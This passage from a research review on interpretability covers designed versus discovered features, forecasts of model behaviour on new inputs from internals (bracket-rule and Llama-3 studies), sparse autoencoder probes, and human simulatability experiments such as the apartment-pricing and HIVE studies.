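*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) reports a more consistent relationship in vision transformers, which process a picture as a series of small patches. The models had to classify pairs of objects by whether they matched in both shape and colour. In training, each shape appeared in only two colours.

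Lepori and colleagues measured disentanglement by copying the shape information from one picture's activations into another's and checking whether the model's answer changed as it should. They then did the same for colour. Across models with different earlier training, those in which the copying worked more often were also more accurate on new shape–colour pairs. This doesn't show that disentanglement caused the better performance. Lepori and colleagues suggest that models whose earlier training used more data may do better at both forming objects and comparing them.

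They also changed the training directly by adding losses. One rewarded a model for storing shape in one half of an early layer and colour in the other. Another, the pipeline loss, encouraged the model to process each object before comparing the objects. The table gives accuracy for models without any earlier training.

| Training | Familiar pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 76.0% |
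| With the separation loss | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| With the pipeline loss | 93.9% | 92.3% |

The separation loss raised accuracy on new pairs by ten points, which is better evidence than the correlation. But most of that gain seems to come from learning the task at all, since accuracy on familiar pairs rose by 18 points, widening the gap between familiar and new pairs from half a point to 8.5. The pipeline loss left a gap of only 1.6 points, so in this task the order of processing mattered at least as much as where the model stored shape and colour.

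On a harder task, judging whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, neither loss was enough alone. With both losses, accuracy was 94.1% on familiar combinations and 77.4% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lepori and colleagues fitted the disentanglement measure partly on pictures containing the new pairs, so it doesn't show whether someone could have predicted from familiar pictures alone which models would fail on those pairs.

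### Modules, roles and fillers

Some designers separate the operations a network performs as well as the information it stores. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on clean pictures and on pictures with one of six distortions, such as blur, inverted colours or a quarter turn. They then tested them on 160 sequences of two to six distortions.

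The modular network has a shared classifier, trained on clean pictures, and one extra layer for each distortion. Each extra layer learns to turn the activations for a distorted picture into those for the clean version. If a test picture is both blurred and inverted, the network applies both layers, one after the other.

This design consistently did better than ordinary training on three datasets of characters, objects and faces. It also did better than training a single network to represent a picture the same way under every distortion, an approach that brought only small gains. A network's success on combinations of distortions didn't correlate with how uniformly it responded to single distortions.

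Mason and colleagues gave the modular network an advantage by choosing its layers according to the distortions they had applied to each test picture. The other networks received no such information. Outside an experiment, users would first need a way to identify the distortions. An inspector would at least know which layers had run, but the study measured only accuracy, so it did not test whether knowing this helps with inspection.

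A more explicit structure stores each object as a set of roles and fillers. A role is a kind of property, such as colour, and a filler is its value, such as red. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, built an attention layer that works on such objects. They represent a red square as

O = r_colour ⊗ f_red + r_shape ⊗ f_square

where ⊗ multiplies every number in the role by every number in the filler to make a grid. If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each role fills its own row. With red as (1, 0, 0) and square as (0, 1, 0), the colour row is (1, 0, 0) and the shape row is (0, 1, 0). To make the square blue, the model only has to replace the first row with (0, 0, 1).

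The layer finds objects that match a given filler, such as yellow, reads the filler of another role, such as shape, and attaches a transformed version of that filler to a role in the output. In the experiments, it had to replace one property of an object with the same property of another object. Over five training runs each, a single such layer had a lower error than two standard designs, one layer of ordinary attention and a small residual network, on combinations held out of training, including red squares and squares on the right.

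The advantage remained when Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz added interactions between factors, but these interactions were milder than those in the earlier picture experiments. They added a mixture of shape and colour to the representation but left the separate shape and colour values in place, so the model never had to recover both from the same pixels. They also supplied all the factor values by hand, and they warn that the advantage may not persist when several layers are stacked.

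If the trained layer replaces one row and leaves the others unchanged, a person could work out its answer for any new combination by hand. To test this, someone would have to write down those answers first and then compare them with its output. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz measured only the size of the layer's errors.

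## Predicting behaviour on new inputs from a model's internals

Two groups of researchers have predicted how models would behave on new inputs and then checked their predictions. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict which of two rules a model would follow on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. Both groups studied ordinary transformers, so their results show how well behaviour can be predicted without designed features.

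### Scoring a forecast

Both groups scored forecasts by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Mahinpei and colleagues also used in their work on leakage. For example, a forecaster might rate how likely each of five answers is to be correct.

| Answer | Forecaster's rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Correct |
| B | 0.7 | Correct |
| C | 0.6 | Wrong |
| D | 0.4 | Correct |
| E | 0.2 | Wrong |

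There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher rating in every pair except D with C, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of correct answers a forecaster accepts against the share of wrong ones, as the cutoff for acceptance falls, and the area under it equals the share of pairs in the right order.

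AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so halving them all would leave it at 0.83. A forecaster who gives every answer the same rating gets 0.5, even if 95% of the answers are correct and guessing "correct" every time would usually be right. AUC is therefore a fair test of whether someone can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but a user can't work out from it where to set the cutoff or how many mistakes to expect there.

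### Forecasting which rule a model will follow

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data:

- Equal count: the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: the string also never has more closing than opening brackets at any point, reading from the left.

Every training string either satisfied both rules, like `(())`, or broke both, like `()))`. Strings such as `))((`, which satisfy equal count but not nesting, appeared only in the test. As with the red circles and blue squares, accuracy on inputs like those in training couldn't show which rule a model had learned.

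Li and colleagues trained 270 models that differed in number of layers, attention heads per layer, random seed and weight decay (a setting that shrinks weights during training). All judged at least 99% of held-out familiar strings correctly. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, 66 models followed equal count every time, and 28 followed nesting at least 90% of the time. Another 18 judged each string by its first bracket alone, which a forecaster choosing between the two intended rules would not have predicted. These 18 can't have used the first-bracket rule on familiar strings, because it would often have failed there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

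To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at where its attention heads attended on familiar strings, at the position where the model outputs its answer. They call a bracket a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point in the string. A head counts as hierarchical if its attention cleanly separates violations from other brackets in at least 80% of the strings that contain both. The equal-count rule doesn't require this information, so its presence suggests that the model has learned the nesting rule.

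Most hierarchical heads were one of two types. A violation-detecting head always favours the violations. A sign-matching head favours them only when the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise favours the brackets that are not violations.

| String | Type | Opening minus closing brackets so far | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | Familiar | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Brackets 3 and 4 | Brackets 3 and 4 |
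| `)(((` | Familiar | −1, 0, 1, 2 | Bracket 1 | Brackets 2, 3 and 4 |
| `))((` | New | −1, −2, −1, 0 | Brackets 1, 2 and 3 | Bracket 4 |

No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed nesting on most of the new strings. About a third of the models that followed nesting had no hierarchical head, so the check missed them.

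Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on held-out models. They compared forecasts from the heads with forecasts from 15 summary statistics of attention, such as the share that falls on the last tenth of the string, and with forecasts from the model's training settings alone. The table gives the AUC for predicting whether a model follows nesting.

| Basis of the forecast | Models set aside at random | Models with settings the forecaster hadn't seen |
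|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary numbers about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the forecaster had already seen models with the same settings, forecasts from those settings were the most accurate. Without such models, forecasts from settings fell almost to chance, while forecasts from internals kept much of their accuracy. Examining internals therefore seems most useful when the forecaster has seen no similar models.

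The summary numbers did at least as well as the heads, although their definitions don't involve nesting and a person couldn't read a rule from them. So a model's internals can help predict its behaviour even without an explanation that anyone understands. For designed features, evidence that the internals are predictive therefore isn't evidence that their readability helped.

### The question-formation test

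A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. In training, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" became "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, since they are the same word here. In the new sentences, such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first auxiliary belongs to a different clause. Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", and moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

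Li and colleagues looked for an attention head in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the main-clause rule on new sentences, with an AUC of 0.76 on held-out models. The models had the same architecture and training settings and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their settings could not have been used to predict which ones would follow the rule.

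Checking for the head improved predictions modestly. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had the head, and 76% of those followed the main-clause rule. Of all the models that followed the rule, 85% had the head. About 53 of the 79 models therefore followed the rule, so predicting it for every model would have been right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for predictions based on the head.

### Heads that predict a rule without supporting it

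Li and colleagues tested whether hierarchical heads helped produce the rule they predicted. They ablated the bracket models' attention by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. This weakened nesting in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but strengthened it in models with sign-matching heads. The sign-matching heads had been interfering with the rule, even though they were just as strongly associated with it.

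The result held when the researchers ablated one head at a time and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern. They suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning nesting, or that they may work on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings did consistently favour violations on new ones.

This reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by what they do on the new strings, which a forecaster hasn't seen. When they classified heads by what they do on familiar strings, as the forecasts require, ablation tended to weaken nesting for both types, so the heads used in the forecasts may have mostly supported the rule. The question-formation models also showed no reversal. Ablating their predictive heads changed behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.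 Li and colleagues present the bracket result as proof that a predictive feature can work against the behaviour it predicts, but they don't claim that this is typical.

In these ablations, equalising attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed behaviour on new strings substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models, at 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may have backup circuits that compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones.

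An inspector who switches off a component and sees no change on familiar inputs could wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter. The pruned circuits of weight-sparse models could have the same problem, since a node that pruning discards might matter on other kinds of input.

### Forecasting whether an answer is correct

Huang and colleagues made forecasts about single answers from one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used five tasks:

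- Indirect object identification: complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", where the answer is "Anna".
- PriceTag: say whether an item's price falls within a given range.
- RAVEL: recall facts.
- MMLU: answer multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.
- UnlearnHP: follow instructions.

For each task, they made new inputs by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, they replaced dollar signs with lira signs, added typos, or rephrased or translated the prompt. They chose changes that made the model less accurate. The currency change lowered its accuracy on PriceTag from 96% to 91%.

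Both of their methods need a hypothesis about an intermediate quantity that the model computes. In the sentence about Anna and Ben, this quantity is whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers use familiar inputs to search for directions in the model's activations that store this quantity. They accept a set of directions if copying the activations along them from one sentence to another changes the answer as the hypothesis implies.

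The first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed this quantity properly for a new input:

1. Run the model on the new sentence and save the activations that should mean "first name".
2. Copy them into a familiar sentence that the model completes correctly, such as "Carla and Dan went to the park, and Carla threw a ball to". The normal answer is "Dan", the second name.
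3. See whether the model now answers "Carla", the first name.
4. Repeat with other familiar sentences. If the answer changes as expected in nine out of ten, the score is 0.9.

A high score suggests that the model handled the new sentence by the same method that works on familiar ones, so its answer is probably right.

The other method, value probing, needs less computation. Huang and colleagues train a simple classifier on familiar inputs to read "first" or "second" from the saved activations, then use its confidence to forecast whether the model will be right. If the activations for a new sentence fall between the two values, the classifier's confidence is low and the method predicts a mistake.

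The researchers compared these methods with the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its output) and with probes trained directly to separate right answers from wrong ones. Half the answers in each test were correct. The table shows the AUC for two of the tasks.

| Basis of the forecast | PriceTag, familiar | PriceTag, new currency | UnlearnHP, familiar | UnlearnHP, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
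| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.682 | 0.739 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.940 | 0.648 |
| Probe on the causal quantity | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.940 | 0.650 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.774 | 0.649 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.919 | 0.772 |

A probe on the last token looked like the best or joint-best choice on familiar inputs, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing on new inputs, where counterfactual simulation did best. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests with changed inputs, and across all ten it improved on the average AUC of earlier methods by 13.84%. Value probing was competitive in only some of these tests.

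### Why causal features held up, and where they didn't

Huang and colleagues searched the model's layers and found many features that predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but very few that still did so on new ones. Those few were the same features that had a causal effect on the answer. Their explanation is that a feature the model doesn't use can correlate with correct answers by accident, and a change in the inputs can break that correlation. The last-token probe worked where the last token lay on the path from the causal quantity to the answer.

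Some features in early layers had a strong causal effect on the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right. The model probably computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

The methods also depend on someone knowing roughly how the model does the task. For MMLU, the researchers knew little more than that every question is multiple choice. On familiar questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the model's own confidence at 0.810. With a distracting passage added, counterfactual simulation scored 0.810 and confidence scored 0.770, so even this partial knowledge was somewhat useful.

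Counterfactual simulation starts from the model's activations on the new input and needs an extra run for every familiar sentence, so it can't predict an output before anyone runs the model. It works more as a warning that an answer is doubtful, which could help an auditor decide which answers to check first. Li and colleagues, by contrast, predicted a model's behaviour on a whole class of strings without running it on any of them.

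The two studies seem to disagree about causality because they address different questions. Huang and colleagues fix the model and change the input, so a feature that isn't part of the computation can stop matching the answer. Li and colleagues compare many models and use a head as a sign of how training turned out. Such a sign can be reliable without causing anything, and they liken it to genetics studies that link red hair to a person's response to painkillers.

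A forecaster who uses a sign needs many similar models whose behaviour on new inputs is already known, which is easy to arrange with bracket strings but hard with a single large model in commercial use. Using a causal feature instead requires knowing how the model performs the task. Designed features might supply some of that knowledge, since the designers of a concept bottleneck know from the start which quantities lie between the input and the answer.

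### Whether discovered features keep their meaning

Sparse autoencoders can find features without a prior hypothesis about the task. To be useful for prediction, these features must keep their meaning on new inputs, which two studies from 2025 tested by using them as detectors. These tests measure what a feature indicates about the input, not whether anyone can forecast the model's output.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful requests from the activations of the language model Gemma 2. They tested the probes on requests from different sources, which included new forms of disguise and new harmless requests that looked harmful. They expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to work well on these requests, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

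An ordinary probe, which could use all the activations, had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar requests and above 0.999 on new ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features classified familiar requests almost perfectly but did worse than the ordinary probe on new ones.

Part of the trouble was that the autoencoder only approximates the model's activations, and the information it discarded mattered mainly on new requests. On familiar requests, an ordinary probe that Smith and colleagues trained on the approximation scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations. On new requests, the gap was 0.048.

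Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets, eight of which had a shifted version. Ordinary probes again did better on the shifted data. Their summary of the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

One of their examples shows that a label can be correct for English text but fail for French. A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. The feature responded more strongly to the phrase in English than in any of the 15 other languages they tried, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Someone relying on the label would have wrongly predicted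 a response to *salon*. Other labels named the wrong concept altogether. A feature labelled as responding to the names of researchers actually identified Italian things, with an AUC of 0.989.

An autoencoder's features may also change when researchers train it again. Li and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose as evidence that the features depend on the training data. The paper's title, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, suggests that the features can differ even when the data are the same.

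### What the autoencoder results imply

Smith and colleagues are unsure why their expectation failed. "Harmful intent" may not reduce to a few simple concepts, even with a perfect set of features. The autoencoder may have missed some of the relevant concepts. Or it may represent accidental patterns as neatly as meaningful ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few features wouldn't make it more likely to use the meaningful ones.

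In a discussion of their post, Sam Marks argued that the experiment doesn't really test the quality of the features. Even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into understandable parts, he would not necessarily expect a probe limited to a few of those parts to generalise better. He thinks a fairer test of interpretability would let people choose which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features. One of the researchers behind the post replied that the size of the gap is still evidence against autoencoders, because it implies that they failed to find the right concepts.

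Kantamneni and colleagues ran a test close to the one Marks prefers, but with a language model in place of a person. The model read descriptions of eight features and ranked the features by relevance to the task. On two tasks with shifted data, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052. The descriptions therefore helped a little, but the gain was much smaller than the loss caused by the shift.

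Another participant in the discussion proposed testing whether features can predict the model's behaviour, for example by predicting a refusal when the model has read only part of the request. This would be a better test of predictability than asking whether the features match human categories. A model might have its own version of "harmful" that differs slightly from the human one, and a feature for that version would be a flawed detector of harmful requests but a good guide to what the model does next.

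These failures don't show that designed features would do better, since Koh and colleagues' bird concepts also became less accurate when the backgrounds changed. In their table of judgements, Lee and colleagues give concept bottlenecks a "no" for prediction and autoencoders and probes a "maybe".

### How to test whether design helps

The forecasts of Li and Huang and their colleagues establish that people can predict some behaviour on new inputs without designed features. The remaining question is whether design makes the predictions better. A direct test would combine forecasts like the bracket-counting predictions of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI with a matched comparison like that of Mack and colleagues:

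1. Choose a task whose training data fit at least two rules, such as the bracket strings.
2. Train many designed models and many ordinary ones on the same data, and match them for accuracy on familiar inputs.
3. Give forecasters the internals of each model and its behaviour on familiar inputs. For the ordinary models, let them use the best available tools for discovering features, with the same time and computing power.
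4. Have them commit to forecasts before anyone runs the models on new inputs. The forecasts should cover the general rule and some individual outputs.
5. Have other forecasters do the same without access to the internals, using only training settings and behaviour on familiar inputs.

The forecasters could be people, as in forward simulation, or automatic methods like those of Li and colleagues. The final step matters because design could change how predictable a model is from the outside as well as how much its internals reveal. Suppose the experiment gave these invented AUCs:

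| Models | Forecast without internals | Forecast with internals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Designed | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A user who only wants a predictable model should choose an ordinary one, even though access to internals adds 0.20 for the designed models and 0.10 for the ordinary ones. A supporter of designed features could report the larger gain as a success. An experiment that measured only the designed models, or only the gain from access to internals, would not show that the ordinary models are the better choice for this user.

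A small test of this kind needn't take much computation. Li and colleagues trained their bracket models in about 25 hours on a single H100, a chip commonly used for AI. Sparse models take more computation to train, but at this size it would still be practical to train many of them.

A harder problem arises if the design changes which rule the models learn. If nearly every designed model followed the nesting rule, there would be too few exceptions to calculate a meaningful AUC. Li and colleagues had this problem with ordinary models and could score only six of their nine combinations of depth and weight decay. The designed models would be highly predictable because they behaved alike, and a forecaster could do just as well without reading their features.

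## Whether people can predict a model and catch its mistakes

Li and Huang and their colleagues used statistical formulas to make their forecasts, but a person reading a model's features has to notice the relevant ones, combine them correctly and decide how far to trust the result. In some experiments, people who could see inside a model were worse at correcting its mistakes than people who couldn't.

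### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In a forward simulation test, participants study some inputs with the model's outputs, and sometimes an explanation of each output. They then see a new input and guess the model's output. The score is the share of guesses that match the model's output if the outputs are categories, and usually the average gap between the two if they are numbers. The target is always the model's output, even if that output is wrong.

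In a counterfactual simulation test, participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then guess what the model will do after a specific change to the input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this version to test explanations of language models. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants make the change themselves and try to alter the output. (Huang and colleagues gave the same name to their method of copying activations, which doesn't involve human participants.)

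*Rules or Weights?* also distinguishes between guesses that match the model and guesses that match an explanation's simplified account of it. A participant may understand an approximate explanation perfectly and still be wrong about the model. A strict concept bottleneck with a simple second stage avoids this problem because the rule shown to the participant is the one that produces the answer.

A study can compare groups of participants fairly only if every group sees the same model outputs. Suppose one group sees a model with readable features that is right 95% of the time, and another sees an ordinary model that is right 75% of the time. Participants who know the subject could predict the readable model more accurately just by giving the correct answer each time, without looking at its features. Using the same outputs for every group removes this advantage, but the comparison then measures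 only what people gain from seeing the features, not any effect the design has on the outputs.

### Two features or eight, visible or hidden

The largest study of this kind is by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total and registered their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The simpler version used two features:

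price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these three numbers and added small adjustments for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. All participants saw the prediction and all eight facts about each apartment, and some also saw the weights. For the main comparisons, the researchers chose apartments that both versions priced the same to the nearest $100,000, so all participants saw the same predictions.

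Because these features are plain facts, a label such as "bathrooms" stays accurate on new inputs. The experiments therefore test almost only the third premise, that people can follow the rule that turns features into an output.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 for each version of the model and another 250 with no model. After ten practice apartments, they worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. The table shows average results for the ten ordinary apartments, with dollar figures from the version of the paper published in 2021.

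| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
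| No model | | | $331,000 |

Seeing the weights cut the error in guessing the model's prediction by 36% when the model had two features, but with eight features the error was 9% higher when the weights were visible. Even $132,000 is a large error for a rule this short. Rounding could add at most $50,000 of error for anyone who did the sum, so many participants were probably estimating by eye.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference ($155,000 against $151,000). Across both versions, people who saw the weights made predictions about $12,000 further from the model's than people who didn't. Following the model would have helped them, because its average error on these ten apartments was about $178,000, lower than any group's.

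The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people. The pattern was the same. The average error in guessing the model's prediction was $12,000 for the visible two-feature model and $20,000 to $26,000 for the others.

### The overpriced apartments

The last two apartments were meant to expose the model's main weakness, the $350,000 it adds for every bathroom. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million and the eight-feature model at $1.10 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model gives it a price of

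3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

There was no true price to compare this with, but the researchers were confident that it was far too high. A participant who noticed the odd layout should have estimated a much lower price.

The researchers expected visible weights to help people notice the model's mistake, but people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment. The published statistics imply a gap of about $37,000 between the visible and hidden groups in the first experiment, or a fifth of a standard deviation. In the second experiment, the gap was about $6,700 on a price of roughly $150,000, or a third of a standard deviation. These effects are small, but they go against the usual argument for readable models.

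For the two-bathroom apartment, seeing the model's weights did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction. But people who saw the weights made larger errors in estimating the sale price, and people without a model did better than those with one.

### Testing the information-overload explanation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons for this result. One is information overload, since a screen full of weights may distract people from an odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have already seen. Participants estimated an apartment's price while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who could see the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions more accurately, so they had a higher number in front of them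 when the model overpriced an apartment. Those who couldn't see the weights guessed too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout.

In the third experiment, 1,000 participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew there was a model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers measured the revision by the weight of advice:

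|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of 0.4. On this measure, the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one again did not differ significantly. Seeing the weights also no longer made people worse at correcting the overpriced apartments. Both explanations fit this result, since participants had already studied each apartment and the number on their screen was now their own first estimate.

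The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, was designed to separate the two explanations. It used only the two-feature model and dropped the step in which participants guessed its prediction. Half the participants saw a warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Two apartments did, the earlier one with three bathrooms and an even more unusual one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

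Without the warning, people again stayed closer to the inflated prices when they saw the weights, by a little over a third of a standard deviation on both apartments. The effect therefore doesn't depend on anchoring to an earlier guess. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the first apartment and shrank to about 0.16 standard deviations for the more unusual one, where it was no longer significant.

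This supports the overload explanation but doesn't prove it. The warning told people which apartments to be suspicious of, which would help anyone who had missed the problem, whatever the reason. The researchers also didn't measure what participants were looking at. They suggest that a decision aid could flag unusual inputs automatically, ask for the user's own estimate first, and hide the weights until the user asks for them.

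### Prototype models on text and tables

The apartment model is much simpler than a neural network. Prototype networks are neural networks designed to classify each input by its similarity to stored examples, called prototypes. In principle, a person can predict the network's answer by finding the prototype that a new input most resembles.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this on two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, and judging from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their prototype model turns an input x into a list of numbers, g(x), and scores each class by its closest prototype p:

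score = the largest value of exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²) among that class's prototypes

The score is 1 when the input lands exactly on a prototype and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The explanation shows the closest prototype and the words or facts that contributed most to the input's similarity to it.

The researchers recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 guesses. The forward test had four stages:

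1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true answers and the model's outputs.
2. They guessed the model's outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They guessed again on the same new inputs.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input with its true answer and the model's output, and guessed the model's output for an edited version of the input. They then guessed again with an explanation of the original output. In both tests, the change between the two rounds measured the explanations' effect.

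Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs so that the model was right on half of them, which meant a participant who always gave the true answer would score 50%. Half the edits in the counterfactual test changed the model's output.

Prototype explanations raised participants' accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1 to 18), from an average of about 63%. In the forward test, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Hase and Bansal suggest that the explanations may help only when they are on the screen beside the input. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples.

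One review in the counterfactual test read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model classified it as positive. The edited version replaced the opening with "Mostly just bothers". The explanation marked "but" and "funny" as important. Both words remained after the edit, which suggested that the output would stay positive, and it did. Five of six guesses were correct with an explanation and three of six without, but the first count also includes participants who saw explanations from LIME, a different method.

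LIME approximates an ordinary network around one input with a simple linear model. On the census data, LIME raised people's accuracy by 11.3 points across the two tests, while the prototype model raised it by 1.7. People therefore gained at least as much on this data from explanations of an ordinary network as from a network with designed structure.

Neither gain is well established. Each combination of method and task had only a handful of participants, and the two main results tables contain twenty comparisons, so on average one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. The study compares each model with and without explanations, so it doesn't show whether a prototype model is easier to predict than an ordinary one.

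### Prototype models on pictures

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether people could tell when an image classifier was right. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited online, and most of the studies used photographs of birds. They tested three designed models and one ordinary network:

- ProtoPNet stores ten small image patches for each of 200 species. It finds the part of a new picture most similar to each patch and adds up the weighted similarities.
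- ProtoTree asks a series of questions, each about whether a stored patch appears in the picture, until it reaches a species.
- BagNet scores small regions of the picture separately for each species and picks the species with the highest total.
- GradCAM is a method that draws a heatmap of the regions that mattered to an ordinary network.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

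| Model | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions from every model, though somewhat fewer from the designed models than from the ordinary network. When choosing among four species, they did best with the ordinary network. The last column covers only pictures that the model classified correctly. On misclassified pictures, their accuracy fell to 26.4% for GradCAM and 32.0% for BagNet, where guessing would give 25%. Kim and colleagues didn't run that test for the prototype models.

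Participants shown GradCAM or BagNet heatmaps also had to identify which species the model had chosen, a task close to forward simulation. With BagNet, they only had to find the heatmap with the most red in it. This rule is easy to state but was hard to apply by eye because the four maps looked much alike. Participants identified the model's choice 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. With GradCAM, the figures were 69.2% and 53.6%.

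The first premise, that a feature means what it appears to mean, did not hold well for the prototype models, because they measured similarity differently from people. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each stored patch was to the matching part of the picture. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's own similarity scores was 0.06. ProtoPNet showed no positive relationship either. Participants did understand the tree structure, since they correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree.

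*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE didn't show prototype models as they actually work. HIVE sorted the prototypes by class, hid the similarity scores, and asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which tend to be unreliable. These choices may explain some of the low scores. But Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because people in their pilot studies found the full ones overwhelming. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, and participants made decisions at only the last two on the path. If a model's explanation has to be cut this much before people can use it, they can't follow the model's full rule.

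### Liking an explanation and learning from it

People can value explanations that don't help them. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2% more accurate than one with explanations for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses. They also rated their understanding lower after seeing their scores.

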